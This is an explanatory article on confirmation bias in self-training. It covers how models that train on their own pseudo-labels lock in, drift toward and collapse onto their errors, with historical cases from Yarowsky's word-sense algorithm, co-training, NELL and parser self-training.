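# Confirmation bias in self-training: how models reinforce their own labeling errors

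## The self-training loop and how it reinforces a mistake

Self-training is a way for a machine learning model to learn from unlabeled data. The model first trains on a small set of examples labeled by hand. It then predicts labels for a much larger unlabeled set, and some of these predictions, called pseudo-labels, become training targets for the next version of the model. This is useful because photographs, recordings and sentences are easy to collect, while labeling them takes time and sometimes an expert. But the model's incorrect predictions enter the training set along with its correct ones. Training on a mistake makes the model more confident in it, which researchers call confirmation bias.

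### Probabilities, loss and the loop

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for instance ten kinds of object in a photograph. A neural network does this by computing a probability for every class. The class with the highest probability is its prediction, and that highest probability is its confidence. (Whether predictions at 90% confidence are in fact right 90% of the time is the question of calibration, and deep networks often do badly on it.)

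Training changes the network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how poorly the outputs fit the labels. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy. For an example with one labeled class, it equals −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives that class. At p = 0.9 the loss is about 0.11, and at p = 0.01 it is about 4.6. The formula uses only the label and the network's output, so the loss is calculated the same way whether the label is right or wrong.

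Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, a survey of the method, give the basic loop as an algorithm:

1. Train a classifier on the human-labeled examples.
2. Run it on the unlabeled examples.
3. Select the predictions whose confidence passes a threshold, and make each predicted class a pseudo-label.
4. Move those examples from the unlabeled pool to the training set, and train a new classifier on human labels and pseudo-labels together.
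5. Repeat until the pool is empty or no remaining example passes.

Besides being cautious, taking only the confident part of the pool in step 3 lets each round start from a slightly different training set. Amini and colleagues note that if the classifier labeled the whole pool in the first round, retraining would only produce a classifier that performs like the previous one. The loss in step 4 is the average over the human labels, plus the average over the pseudo-labels multiplied by an adjustable weight, plus a penalty that keeps the classifier simple.

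The teacher model supplies the pseudo-labels, and the student model trains on them. In the algorithm above, the teacher is the classifier from the previous round. Deep-learning versions often run the loop much faster, with one network in both roles. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) recomputes the pseudo-labels after every epoch, or full pass through the training data.

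### Why unlabeled data can help at all

Unlabeled data can help a classifier under the cluster assumption, which is that points in the same dense region tend to share a class. Suppose the data form two dense groups with a thin gap between them, and people have labeled one point in each. Two labels barely constrain the boundary between the classes, so a classifier could easily draw it through the middle of a group. The unlabeled points show where the gap is. Self-training uses this information indirectly. The points it labels confidently usually lie far from the current boundary. Once they join the training set, a boundary that cuts through their group increases the training loss, so retraining pushes the boundary toward the gap.

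According to the survey's interpretation of the theory, unlabeled examples help only when the way inputs cluster is related to their classes, and in some cases they have had no effect on performance.

Under the cluster assumption, the density of the data indicates which points belong together, but not which class they belong to. If the first classifier puts the wrong label on most of a dense group, self-training spreads that label through the rest of the group, just as it would have spread the right one.

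### One round in numbers

In a hypothetical dataset, 250 images have human labels and 10,000 have none. The model trains on the 250 and predicts labels for the 10,000, and 6,000 of its predictions pass the confidence threshold. If 95% of those are right, which would be a good result from so few labels, the training set gains 5,700 correct labels and 300 wrong ones. The wrong labels now outnumber the human labels. In a random batch of 100 training examples, about four have a human label and about five have a wrong label from the model.

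Engineers can give the human labels more weight. If the loss averages human labels and pseudo-labels separately and weights the two averages equally, each human label counts as much as 24 pseudo-labels. This keeps the pseudo-labels from outweighing the 250 human labels, but it does little to correct the 300 wrong pseudo-labels, because the human labels belong to other images.

Retraining on one of the 300 reinforces the mistake, as the derivative of the cross-entropy loss shows. A network computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to a class's score is p − y, where p is the class's probability and y is 1 for the labeled class and 0 for every other. Suppose an image shows a cat, but the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.97, so "dog" becomes the pseudo-label. The derivative for "dog" is 0.97 − 1 = −0.03, so a training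 step raises the dog score and moves the probability closer to 1. A human label of "cat" would have made the derivative 0.97 − 0 = 0.97, lowering the dog score with a gradient about 32 times as large, but the image has no human label.

Nothing else in the loop can flag this image as mislabeled. The model's confidence in the label is above the threshold, as it is for the 5,700 correct ones, and the loss is about 0.03, which is close to perfect. The retrained model will predict the same label because it trained on it. The 250 human labels don't expose the error, since the network can fit all of them and still classify this cat as a dog. A separate test set with human labels would show that roughly 5% of predictions are wrong, but it could not identify the 300 mislabeled images, and its labels would have to come from outside the loop. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a paper on object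 detectors that must work on a new kind of image, describes the same loop, in which a biased model's confident predictions become its supervision, the next iteration reproduces them with higher confidence, and the selection step then admits more like them.

Retraining sometimes fixes a wrong pseudo-label. If a mislabeled cat is surrounded by many correctly labeled cats, training on those neighbors may correct its label. The 300 wrong labels are therefore less dangerous when scattered than when clustered together, although the 95% figure is the same in both cases.

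In *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification*, Bou Dagher, Bu-Dager and Zegarlinski (2026) trained a classifier on 100 labeled photographs of the sky in seven classes, then let it label the other 9,900 at a confidence threshold of 0.95. Over five runs it accepted an average of 3,418 pseudo-labels, of which 94.6% were correct. About 185 were therefore wrong, more than the 100 human labels it started with. The model's mean confidence on the accepted images was 98.4%. The researchers could count the errors only because the dataset has true labels for every image, which they kept out of the selection and the training.

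Retraining on those pseudo-labels did not improve the model. Test accuracy was 64.6%, against 65.0% for a control model that took the same number of extra training steps on the 100 human labels alone, a difference well within the variation between runs. Bou Dagher and colleagues attribute this mainly to selection, because the threshold favored clear skies, which the model already classified well, and admitted few of the mixed cloud scenes where it needed help. Their experiment is therefore good evidence of how many errors enter the training set, but weak evidence of how much harm they do. They also trained only the network's last layers, which probably limited the effect of the wrong labels.

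A falling training loss doesn't show that the labels are correct either. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, trained an image network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and then began to corrupt the labels of one class using the network's own predictions. Each image of that class had a 50% chance of getting a false label. If the network misclassified the image, its prediction became the label. Otherwise, the label was the wrong class with the highest predicted probability. The loss rose briefly and then fell, with no sign of instability. Final accuracy on clean test images of that class averaged between 23% and 50%, depending on how long the corruption lasted, though longer corruption did not always lower accuracy further. The researchers deliberately made this corruption far heavier than the errors in ordinary self-training, so the size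 of the drop does not apply there. The loss still behaves the same way, because it measures how well the network fits whatever labels it receives.

### Confirmation bias: lock-in, drift and collapse

Arazo and colleagues define confirmation bias as "overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels predicted by the network". Overfitting here means learning the particular labels in the training set at the expense of the pattern behind them. They say the model becomes more confident in its wrong predictions, an effect they also measured, and tends to resist new changes. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) still describes confirmation bias as wrong pseudo-labels reinforcing the model's prediction errors.

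The term "confirmation bias" was in use for neural networks by 2017, when *Mean teachers are better role models* (Tarvainen and Valpola, 2017) applied it to a network that generates its own targets. If the training objective puts too much weight on those targets, the network is penalized more for contradicting them than for misclassifying labeled examples, and it stops learning anything new.

In psychology, confirmation bias means that people tend to look for evidence that agrees with what they already believe and to discount the rest. Self-training resembles this only loosely. A person usually has contrary evidence available but gives it too little weight, while a self-training model never receives the contrary evidence for its 300 wrong labels. The model also has no belief to protect, only a loss whose target is its own output. Advice that may help people, such as looking for counterexamples,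 does not help the model unless someone outside the loop provides them.

Confirmation bias can damage a model on very different scales. The smallest is **error lock-in**, where further training no longer revises a particular wrong pseudo-label. The survey's algorithm guarantees this, because it removes each selected example from the unlabeled pool and never relabels it. Methods that recompute pseudo-labels every epoch can revise them, but each epoch of training on the wrong label "dog" makes the model less likely to switch to "cat".

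**Drift** affects a whole class. Suppose 200 of the 300 errors are cats labeled "dog", and 700 images in total carry the pseudo-label "dog". Then 29% of the images the next model learns as dogs are cats, and it will label more of the remaining cats as dogs.

Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, built a toy model of this process. They study test-time adaptation, in which a trained model keeps training on its own predictions for the unlabeled inputs it receives in use. The toy data are numbers from two bell curves, one for each class. The classifier stores a mean and a spread for each class, assigns each number to the class that fits it better, and then shifts each stored mean toward the average of the numbers just assigned to that class. If the true means are 0 and 4, and a tenth of the numbers assigned to class 0 really belong to class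 1, the average of the assigned numbers is 0.4, and the stored mean for class 0 moves toward it. With equal spreads, the boundary halfway between the stored means then moves from 2 toward 2.2, so the classifier assigns to class 0 some numbers it used to assign to class 1. Hoang and colleagues deliberately introduced the errors into their simulation, but they derived the result that a rising error rate eventually leads the classifier to assign all the data to class 0 and never predict class 1 again.

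That end state is **collapse**, in which the model assigns every input to one class or a handful of classes. Hoang and colleagues formally define collapse somewhat more broadly, as the point where the probability of predicting some class that occurs in the data has gone to zero. The loss doesn't prevent collapse, because when every pseudo-label is "dog", a network that always predicts "dog" has almost no loss on the unlabeled data. Arazo and colleagues saw the same tendency early in training, when most predictions are still wrong, and added a penalty that grows as the average prediction moves away from an even spread over the classes.

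Collapse is easier to notice than lock-in because the bunching of predictions is visible without any true labels. But bunching doesn't always mean collapse. If a camera records only dogs for an hour, a healthy model's predictions will bunch in the same way, which is why *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) rejects penalties that force an even spread of predictions.

Real networks degrade in this way over long runs. Hoang and colleagues ran an existing adaptation method 20 times over the same corrupted version of the CIFAR-10 test images. It improved on the original model during the first few passes, but then its error rose until it was worse than no adaptation at all. In their view, a collapsed model can recover only if its original weights are restored. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, try to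 act earlier. When predictions become more concentrated than their running average, they reset only the layers nearest the output, where they expect the damage to begin. All of these experiments adapt on unlabeled inputs alone. Ordinary self-training keeps its human labels in every round, which makes full collapse less likely, though the model can still drift.

### Why these errors are worse than random ones

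In a training set of 6,250 examples, 300 wrong labels might not be alarming if the errors were random, but errors in pseudo-labels depend on the features of each example. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, distinguishes this kind of error from errors that are independent of the example. With independent errors, a dog may be more likely to be labeled "cat" than "fish", but every dog has the same chance of each error. With pseudo-labels, the network mislabels as dogs the cats whose features it already places near those of dogs. The 300 wrong labels therefore share a pattern, which the network can learn easily.

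Kamabattula, Musini and colleagues (2021), in *Generation and Analysis of Feature-Dependent Pseudo Noise for Training Deep Neural Networks*, compared a network's own labeling errors with randomly placed ones. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and saved its predictions when 80% were right. They used those predictions as the labels of a new training set, so 20% of its labels were wrong. They then built a second set with the same rate of confusion between every pair of classes, but picked the mislabeled images at random.

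On the matching set with random label errors, a network learned the correct labels first and the wrong ones only late in training, and its test accuracy fell as it fitted the wrong ones. On the set with network-made errors, it fitted both correct and wrong labels from the beginning, and its test accuracy hardly changed late in training. The same difference appeared on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, when half the labels were wrong.

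A common way to find bad labels is to look for the ones a network is slow to fit. That delay largely disappears when a network made the errors, and Kamabattula and colleagues conclude that existing training methods for noisy labels do not carry over to such errors. In the experiment, unlike in self-training, the network that made the errors was learning those same images from true labels at the time. In self-training, the student also often starts from the teacher's weights, which would presumably make the errors even easier to learn.

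## Bootstrapping from a few seed labels, 1965–2010

Self-training predates modern deep networks by decades. In *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, Scudder (1965) analyzed a machine that has to detect a fixed but unknown pattern that appears at random in noisy measurements. If a teacher tells the machine after each measurement whether the pattern was present, it converges to the matched filter, the best possible detector for that pattern. Scudder then removed the teacher and had the machine treat its own decisions as correct. This machine does not converge to the matched filter, but Scudder found that it performs almost as well in any practical case.

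A simplified version of the problem shows how both can be true. Suppose each measurement is a single number that averages 0 without the pattern and 2 with it, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and that both cases are equally common. The best cutoff is 1, halfway between the averages, and it gives the wrong answer 15.9% of the time. An untaught machine has to estimate the 2 by averaging the measurements it has classified as containing the pattern. That group leaves out the real patterns that noise pushed below the cutoff, which raises the average more than the false alarms lower it. With a cutoff of 1, the average is 2.17. If the machine moves its cutoff to half of that and repeats the process, it settles at an estimate of about 2.23 and a cutoff of about 1.12. This bias remains however much data the machine gets, but it raises the error rate only to 16.0%.

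The bias does little harm here because the machine starts with a sensible cutoff and a correct model of how the data are generated. Later bootstrapping programs, which built large training sets from a handful of labels, often had neither.

### Yarowsky's word-sense algorithm

Yarowsky (1995), in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, brought bootstrapping to wide attention in computational linguistics. The task is to work out which meaning of an ambiguous word a writer intended, for example whether "plant" means a living thing or a factory. Yarowsky's main illustration uses 7,538 occurrences of "plant", none of them labeled. The algorithm works as follows:

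1. **Seed words.** Choose a word that usually accompanies each sense, here "life" and "manufacturing". Occurrences of "plant" with "life" nearby get the label "living" (82 of them), and those with "manufacturing" nearby get the label "factory" (106). The other 7,350, or 98%, stay unlabeled.
2. **Decision list.** Find other neighboring words that separate the two labeled groups. Score each one by the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of one sense given that neighbor divided by the probability of the other sense, and sort the list by score. In the first round, "animal" scores 6.27 for "living" and "equipment" scores 4.70 for "factory".
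3. **Confidence cut-off.** Apply the list to every occurrence, using only the highest-ranked clue in each context. Add the occurrences whose probability passes a threshold to the labeled groups.
4. **One sense per discourse.** Optionally, use the other occurrences in the same document to extend or correct the labels.
5. **Repeat** from step 2 until the labels stop changing.

The seed words lose their importance along the way. In the final list for "plant", "plant growth" and a nearby "car" rank highest.

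Step 4 relies on a regularity that Yarowsky measured on 37,232 hand-labeled examples. When an ambiguous word occurs more than once in a document, its occurrences have the document's majority sense 99.8% of the time. In one document, the list had labeled an occurrence of "plant parts" as a factory, but three other occurrences were clearly about living plants, so the algorithm changed the label. If the labels in a document disagree substantially, all of its occurrences go back to the unlabeled pool. The rule can't help with about half of the examples, because each is the only occurrence in its document.

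Yarowsky tested the method on twelve words with two senses each. With the simplest seeds, it did worst on "sake", as in "for the sake of" or the Japanese drink.

| Method | Average accuracy, 12 words | Accuracy on "sake" |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the more common sense | 63.9% | 82.8% |
| One seed word for each sense | 90.6% | 59.6% |
| Seeds from dictionary definitions | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| Seeds from a quickly hand-labeled list of frequent neighbors | 95.5% | 96.1% |
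| Dictionary seeds, with one sense per discourse in every round | 96.5% | 97.5% |
| Supervised training on hand-labeled examples | 96.1% | 96.3% |

Comparing the 96.5% with the supervised result slightly favors bootstrapping, because the supervised method did not use a word's other occurrences in the same document. Without that information, the best bootstrapped result was 95.5%, still close to full supervision. The twelve words also have sharply different senses, which makes them easier to disambiguate than words with closely related senses.

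With one seed word for each sense, the result for "sake" was far worse than always choosing the more common sense. Yarowsky attributed weak results of this kind to the inability of a single word to represent a complicated sense. The same loop reached 95.8% accuracy from dictionary seeds, so its success depended heavily on the choice of seeds.

### Undoing early mistakes

The basic self-training algorithm in the survey by Amini and colleagues never changes a pseudo-label, so wrong labels are permanent. Yarowsky's algorithm recomputes its labels in every round. An occurrence of a word keeps its label only while the label's probability stays above the threshold. If new examples show that the clue behind the label is unreliable, the occurrence returns to the unlabeled pool and may later get the other sense.

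This works because language is redundant. A misleading word in a dictionary definition might put some sentences about factories in the "living" group, but those sentences also contain words like "union" and "equipment". As more factory examples enter the training set, these words become strong evidence for the right sense and outrank the misleading one. An error is therefore likely to be corrected when several independent clues contradict it.

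Yarowsky called the process "primarily self-correcting", but found that some strong clues can become entrenched as indicators of the wrong sense. Once the labels have stabilized, the algorithm discourages this by widening its window of neighboring words, which brings in new evidence. It also randomly varies the confidence threshold to dislodge some labels.

For years researchers had little mathematical understanding of why the loop works. In 2002 Steven Abney showed that it works if the data satisfy a particular independence assumption, but it also succeeds on some datasets that violate the assumption. In *Understanding the Yarowsky Algorithm* (2004), he instead analyzed the loop as a procedure that lowers an objective function, which is a sum over all examples. A labeled example contributes the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, on its current label. An unlabeled example contributes the average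 of −ln p over all the senses, which is about 0.69 when the classifier is evenly split between two senses.

Each round lowers the sum in two steps. Retraining changes the classifier to fit the current labels better, and relabeling changes the labels to match the classifier. If the classifier gives "living" a probability of 0.9, the label "living" contributes 0.11 to the sum and "factory" contributes 2.30, so switching the label from "factory" to "living" lowers the sum. Retraining can increase the contribution of unlabeled examples, but Abney proved that relabeling more than offsets this increase.

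Abney's proof covers variants of Yarowsky's algorithm but not the original. In the simplest variant, Abney dropped the adjustable threshold, because it can prevent the loop from reaching a minimum, and did not allow a labeled example to become unlabeled again, although its label can still change. This removes one of the ways Yarowsky's version can recover from labeling errors. More importantly for confirmation bias, the objective, like the ordinary training loss, is just as low for a wrong label that the classifier reproduces confidently as for a right one. Abney's version keeps the seed labels fixed, but the loop can still settle on the wrong senses for the other examples.

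### Co-training: two classifiers that label for each other

One remedy is to have a different classifier supply the labels. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) proposed splitting each example into two "views" and training a separate classifier on each view. For a web page, one view was the words on the page and the other was the words in links pointing to it. When one classifier is confident about a page, its pseudo-label enters the shared training set, so each classifier learns from examples the other labeled confidently.

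Blum and Mitchell tested this on 1,051 pages from four university computer science departments, where the task was to identify the home pages of courses. Training started with 12 labeled pages, three of them course pages. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier labeled four pages from a pool of 75 unlabeled ones, the one it rated most likely to be a course page and the three it rated least likely. Averaged over five random splits, the two classifiers combined had an error rate of 5.0%, compared with 11.1% when trained on the 12 labeled pages alone. Always answering "not a course page" would give an error rate of 22%. The page classifier's error rate fell from 12.9% to 6.2%, while the link classifier's barely fell, from 12.4% to 11.6%, perhaps because links contain so few words. These are large gains, but they come from one small dataset and one task, and Blum and Mitchell called for further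 experiments.

Their theory assumes that either view alone is sufficient to classify an example correctly, given enough labels, and that the views are independent of each other once the class is known. Among course pages, for example, the words on the page must not help to predict the words in the links.

Independence matters because it makes one classifier's mistakes random with respect to the other's view. Suppose the word "handouts" appears on 5% of pages, and 80% of those are course pages. A rule that labels a page as a course page only if it contains "handouts" misses about 82% of course pages and wrongly includes about 1% of the others. The rule is a poor classifier, but its labels can still train the link classifier. If the views are independent, the course pages it misses have the same kinds of links as the ones it finds, so phrases typical of links to course pages are still more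 common under the positive label. Blum and Mitchell proved that a classifier that can learn from randomly mislabeled data can learn from such labels as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1, and here they add up to 0.83.

This argument fails when the two views share blind spots. If the views are identical, the second classifier gets no new information from the first, and co-training becomes ordinary self-training. Real data usually falls between identical and independent views. Nigam et al. found that algorithms that exploit a natural, independent split outperform those that don't, and that an artificial split may help when no natural one exists. But in *Weakly Supervised Natural Language Learning Without Redundant Views* (2003), Ng and Cardie found that self-training did better than co-training on a language task without a natural split, and was less sensitive to its settings.

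Errors also accumulate in co-training as the pseudo-labeled set grows. Pierce and Cardie (2001), in *Limitations of Co-Training for Natural Language Learning from Large Datasets*, used co-training to find simple noun phrases in text, a task that needs far more training examples than sorting web pages. Co-training helped at first, but the labels that the classifiers gave each other got worse, which limited further improvement. Pierce and Cardie proposed having a person correct the labels as the classifiers produced them, which gives up some of the labor savings that made bootstrapping attractive.

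### When the model's assumptions are false

Unlabeled data can reduce accuracy even if the first classifier makes no mistakes. *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models* (Cozman et al., 2003) studies models that describe each class by a probability distribution, such as a bell curve, and fit those distributions to labeled and unlabeled data together. It shows that unlabeled data can increase the error rate where more labeled data would reduce it, and attributes this to bias, the part of a model's error that does not shrink as the dataset grows.

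A made-up example shows how this can happen. Half the birds in a forest belong to species A and weigh about 10 grams. The other half belong to species B, which has equal numbers of females weighing about 14 grams and males weighing about 20. Individual birds differ from these figures by only a few tenths of a gram. The model assumes that each species' weights form a single bell curve and that both curves have the same width, which is false for species B.

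With a few hundred labeled birds, the model estimates average weights of 10 grams for species A and 17 grams for species B. It sets the cutoff at 13.5 grams and classifies nearly every bird correctly. Then it receives 100,000 unlabeled birds. Two bell curves fit all these weights better if one, centered on 11.3 grams, covers species A and the females of B, and the other, centered on 20, covers only the males of B. This grouping reduces the average squared distance from a bird's weight to the center of its curve from 4.5 to 2.7. The cutoff moves to about 16 grams, and the model misclassifies every female of species B, a quarter of all birds. If the additional 100,000 birds had been labeled, the cutoff would have stayed near 13.5.

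Scudder's machine avoided this because its description of the data was correct. In the bird example, the model's description is wrong, and the unlabeled birds outweigh the labels that were compensating for the error.

### Semantic drift and NELL

Bootstrapping also became a common way to collect facts from text. A program that builds a list of cities might start from a few names, find phrases that often appear next to them, such as "mayor of", and use those phrases to find more names. The new names then lead to new phrases. If the program accepts one wrong name, it can pick up phrases that lead to many more wrong names, and the category gradually changes meaning, which researchers call semantic drift.

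In 2010, Tom Mitchell, who had developed co-training with Blum, described an example to *The New York Times* from the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a Carnegie Mellon University system that collected facts from the web around the clock. NELL had built a good list of baked goods until it added "Internet cookies". Because people write about deleting both their Internet cookies and their files, NELL then classified files as baked goods. More mistakes followed until Mitchell removed "Internet cookies" from the list by hand.

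A program that learns only about baked goods is unlikely to catch such an error because it collects only positive examples. Carlson, Betteridge, Hruschka and Mitchell addressed this in 2009 with the Coupled Pattern Learner, which learns many categories at the same time and uses known relationships between them as constraints. If cities and scientists are mutually exclusive, "Boston" and "mayor of" count as evidence for cities and against scientists. The program also constrains relations, accepting a pair of names for "is the chief executive of" only if it has classified one as a person and the other as a company.

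The learner also considers a new name only if the name occurs with at least two accepted phrases, and at least three times as often with accepted phrases as with phrases that count against the category. In each round it accepts at most 100 names and five phrases per category. Mutual exclusion supplies the contrary evidence that plain self-training lacks, but most of this evidence also comes from the learner's own labels. The learner can reject "Internet cookies" as a baked good only if a competing category already contains the term or its typical phrases.

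NELL combined the Coupled Pattern Learner with several other extraction methods, but the facts it accepted still became less accurate over time. Carlson and colleagues reported in 2010 that it had accepted 242,453 facts in 67 days. Human judges checked random samples from three successive periods and estimated that 90% of the facts from the first period were correct, 71% from the second and 57% from the third. Accumulating errors could explain this decline, but it could also have occurred because the easiest facts to extract tend to enter first, and the three estimates can't separate these causes. NELL never withdrew a fact once it had accepted it, so it lacked the safeguard that Yarowsky had built into his algorithm fifteen years earlier.

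## Self-training in statistical parsing, 1997–2009

Most bootstrapping programs of the 1990s made simple choices, such as which of two senses a word has. A parser has a harder task because it outputs a sentence's grammatical structure as a tree, and a sentence of ordinary length has a huge number of possible trees. Drawing the right ones by hand is slow, skilled work, so parsing was an obvious candidate for self-training. Early attempts gained little or nothing. In 2006, a version in which a second model chose the labels produced a clear improvement, and researchers spent the next few years trying to establish why.

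### Trees, treebanks and the F-score

*Statistical Parsing with a Context-free Grammar and Word Statistics* (Charniak, 1997) describes a parser that divides a sentence into labeled groups of words, called constituents, which together form a tree. In the paper's example "Corporate profits rose", the first two words form a noun phrase, "rose" forms a verb phrase, and the two phrases together form a sentence. The parser has grammar rules, such as "a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase", and estimates the probability of each rule by counting how often it occurs in hand-parsed text. It also counts the head of each constituent, which is its most important word, so it can estimate how likely "profits" is as the subject of "rose". The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of all the choices in it, and the parser outputs the most probable tree it finds.

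The hand-parsed text in nearly all of this work is the Penn Treebank, about 40,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. By convention, researchers trained parsers on sections 2 to 21, tuned them on other sections, and reported final results on section 23.

Researchers scored a parser by comparing its constituents with those in hand-made trees. A constituent is correct if it starts and ends at the same words and has the same label. Precision (P) is the share of the parser's constituents that are correct, recall (R) is the share of the hand-made trees' constituents that the parser found, and the F-score combines them as 2PR/(P + R). If the hand-made tree has ten constituents and the parser proposes eight, six of them correct, precision is 75%, recall is 60% and the F-score is 66.7. The best parsers of the period scored around 90, so one more point removed about a tenth of the remaining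 errors.

### Parsers that chose their own labels

Charniak trained his parser on the treebank and ran it on about 30 million words of unparsed *Wall Street Journal* text. He treated the resulting trees as correct and added their counts to the treebank's. On sentences of up to 40 words, the average of precision and recall rose from 86.95% to 87.45%, though about 0.1 points of that gain came from an unrelated change to the model. The improvement was small for 30 times as much text as the treebank contains, and later papers often cite the experiment as having found none.

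A made-up example shows why a parser that learns by counting gains so little from its own output. Some phrases can attach either to a verb or to the noun after it. In "She ate the salad with a fork", "with a fork" belongs with "ate", but in "She ate the salad with olives", "with olives" belongs with "salad". In the example, the treebank has ten ambiguous cases of some kind, six attached to the verb and four to the noun. A parser with no other evidence always picks the more probable attachment, so it attaches all of 1,000 new cases to the verb, and the combined counts become 1,006 to 4.

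The parser's odds in favor of the verb have risen from 1.5 to 1 to about 250 to 1, although it has learned nothing new about where such phrases belong. Suppose a later sentence contains other evidence that favors the noun by 10 to 1. The original parser would have attached the phrase to the noun, but the retrained one attaches it to the verb. This is confirmation bias, and it occurs here without gradients or a neural network. Real parsers use more context and smooth their estimates, so the effect is less extreme.

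Steedman, Osborne and colleagues, in *Bootstrapping Statistical Parsers from Small Datasets*, tried self-training in 2003 with far less labeled data. They first trained two parsers on 500 hand-parsed sentences. In each round, a parser labeled 30 new sentences and retrained on the 20 whose trees it rated most probable. Over about 100 rounds, the Collins parser's F-score on section 23 went from 74.4 to 74.3. Self-training made the other parser worse on development data.

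The same study compared self-training with co-training, in which each parser trained on the other's 20 best-rated trees. Co-training raised the Collins parser's score from 74.4 to 76.9. The gain was modest, since training on 1,000 hand-parsed sentences alone gave 78.6, and co-training from those 1,000 reached only 79.0. On the development data, performance leveled off after about 80 rounds and then began to fall. Steedman and colleagues thought errors in the added trees were the likely cause.

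### A reranker chooses the labels

McClosky, Charniak and Johnson (2006), in *Effective Self-Training for Parsing*, used a parser with two stages. The first stage is a parser of the kind Charniak had built, modified to output its 50 most probable trees for each sentence instead of only the best. The second stage, the reranker, picks one of the 50. It scores each tree on about 1.3 million features, many of which the first stage can't easily represent, such as which words stand on either side of a constituent's boundary. The procedure was as follows:

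1. Train both stages on the hand-parsed *Wall Street Journal* sentences.
2. Run the first stage on unparsed articles from the *Los Angeles Times* to get 50 candidate trees per sentence.
3. Let the reranker pick one tree for each sentence.
4. Add the counts from these trees to the treebank's counts, and retrain the first stage.
5. Parse new sentences with the retrained first stage and the original reranker.

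To isolate the reranker's contribution, McClosky and colleagues also ran a version that skipped step 3 and used the tree the first stage rated most probable. The table shows the F-scores of the first stage alone on section 22 of the treebank.

| *Los Angeles Times* sentences added | First stage picks the tree | Reranker picks the tree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 90.3 |
| 50,000 | 90.1 | 90.7 |
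| 500,000 | 90.0 | 90.9 |
| 750,000 | 89.9 | 91.0 |
| 1,500,000 | 90.0 | 90.8 |

Adding more data made the parser slightly worse when it chose its own labels, but when the reranker chose them, 50,000 sentences were enough for more than half of the eventual gain. Both versions used the same sentences and the same 50 candidate trees per sentence, so the difference comes from which tree was chosen. But the reranker's choices were also more accurate, so this comparison can't show whether the parser improved because a different model chose the labels or simply because the labels were better.

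For the final system, the researchers counted each treebank sentence five times and added 1.75 million sentences from the *Los Angeles Times*. The machine-made trees still outnumbered the hand-made ones by almost nine to one. On section 23, the first stage improved from 89.7 to 91.0, and the full system with the reranker improved from 91.3 to 92.1. The previous best result was 91.0. Retraining the reranker on the new trees gave no significant further improvement.

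The reranker was only partly independent of the first stage. It was trained on the same treebank, it could not propose a tree that was missing from the list of 50, and one of its features was the probability that the first stage had assigned to each tree. But it also used other evidence, and it was not retrained on the labels it chose. In the made-up case above, a reranker that used the words "fork" and "olives" could have attached some of the 1,000 phrases to the noun, which would have kept the counts closer to the true proportions.

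Self-training also made the first stage more confident. It had typically rated its top tree about 4,000 times as probable as its fiftieth, and afterward the ratio was about 17,600. Rising confidence is a sign of confirmation bias only when accuracy doesn't rise with it, and here the top trees had become much more accurate. McClosky and colleagues therefore considered the confidence deserved, although they did not test whether it had risen by the right amount.

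For 66% of the 5,039 sentences that the researchers examined, the parser produced equally good trees before and after self-training. The improvements were concentrated in sentences of 20 to 40 words and in sentences with several conjunctions, which are hard to parse. The parser did not get better at attaching prepositional phrases like "with a fork". The researchers suggested that retraining mainly gives the parser a better general model of what phrases look like, and that a parser can model text almost as well with either attachment as long as it is consistent. If so, self-training would do little to correct an attachment error that the parser makes every time.

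### Moving to other kinds of text

The *Los Angeles Times* is close to the *Wall Street Journal* in style, but parsers lose a lot of accuracy on text that differs more. *Reranking and Self-Training for Parser Adaptation* (2006), by the same three researchers, reports that the standard Charniak parser scored 89.7 on the *Wall Street Journal* and 82.9 on the Brown corpus, which includes fiction, humor and popular science. According to Reichart and Rappoport's *Self-Training for Enhancement and Domain Adaptation of Statistical Parsers* (2007), self-training also improved parsing of the Brown text, but only when the reranker picked the trees.

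*Adapting WSJ-trained parsers to the British National Corpus using in-domain self-training* retrained the same two-stage parser on the original treebank and the parser's own trees for one million sentences from the British National Corpus. The score rose by 0.4 points on the *Wall Street Journal* and by 1.7 on 1,000 newly hand-parsed British sentences. Self-training therefore helped more on the British text, which the treebank represented less well, even though the parser presumably made more mistakes there.

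### Four hypotheses about why it worked

McClosky, Charniak and Johnson said in 2006 that they did not know why the reranker made the difference. In *When is Self-Training Effective for Parsing?* (2008), they tested four possible explanations for the success of self-training.

McClosky and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that a parser's labels become useful only once the parser is accurate enough. They trained a parser on a random tenth of the treebank, 3,995 sentences, and had it label one million news sentences. Training on those labels raised its F-score from 85.8 to 87.7, or to 88.4 when a reranker picked the trees. The parser trained on the full treebank scored 89.9 and got no benefit from its own labels. If there were an accuracy threshold, the stronger parser should have been the one to benefit.

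Fewer search errors explain a small part of the gain from self-training. A parser can't examine every possible tree, so it discards unpromising pieces early and sometimes loses a tree that it would have rated best. Training on more text might sharpen its probabilities and make such losses rarer. The researchers found that in only 2.5% of cases, the self-trained system's final choice was missing from the original parser's list but would have won if it had been there. When they added to that list any tree that the self-trained parser had found and the original parser considered possible, the score rose from 91.5 to 91.7. Full self-training reached 92.0.

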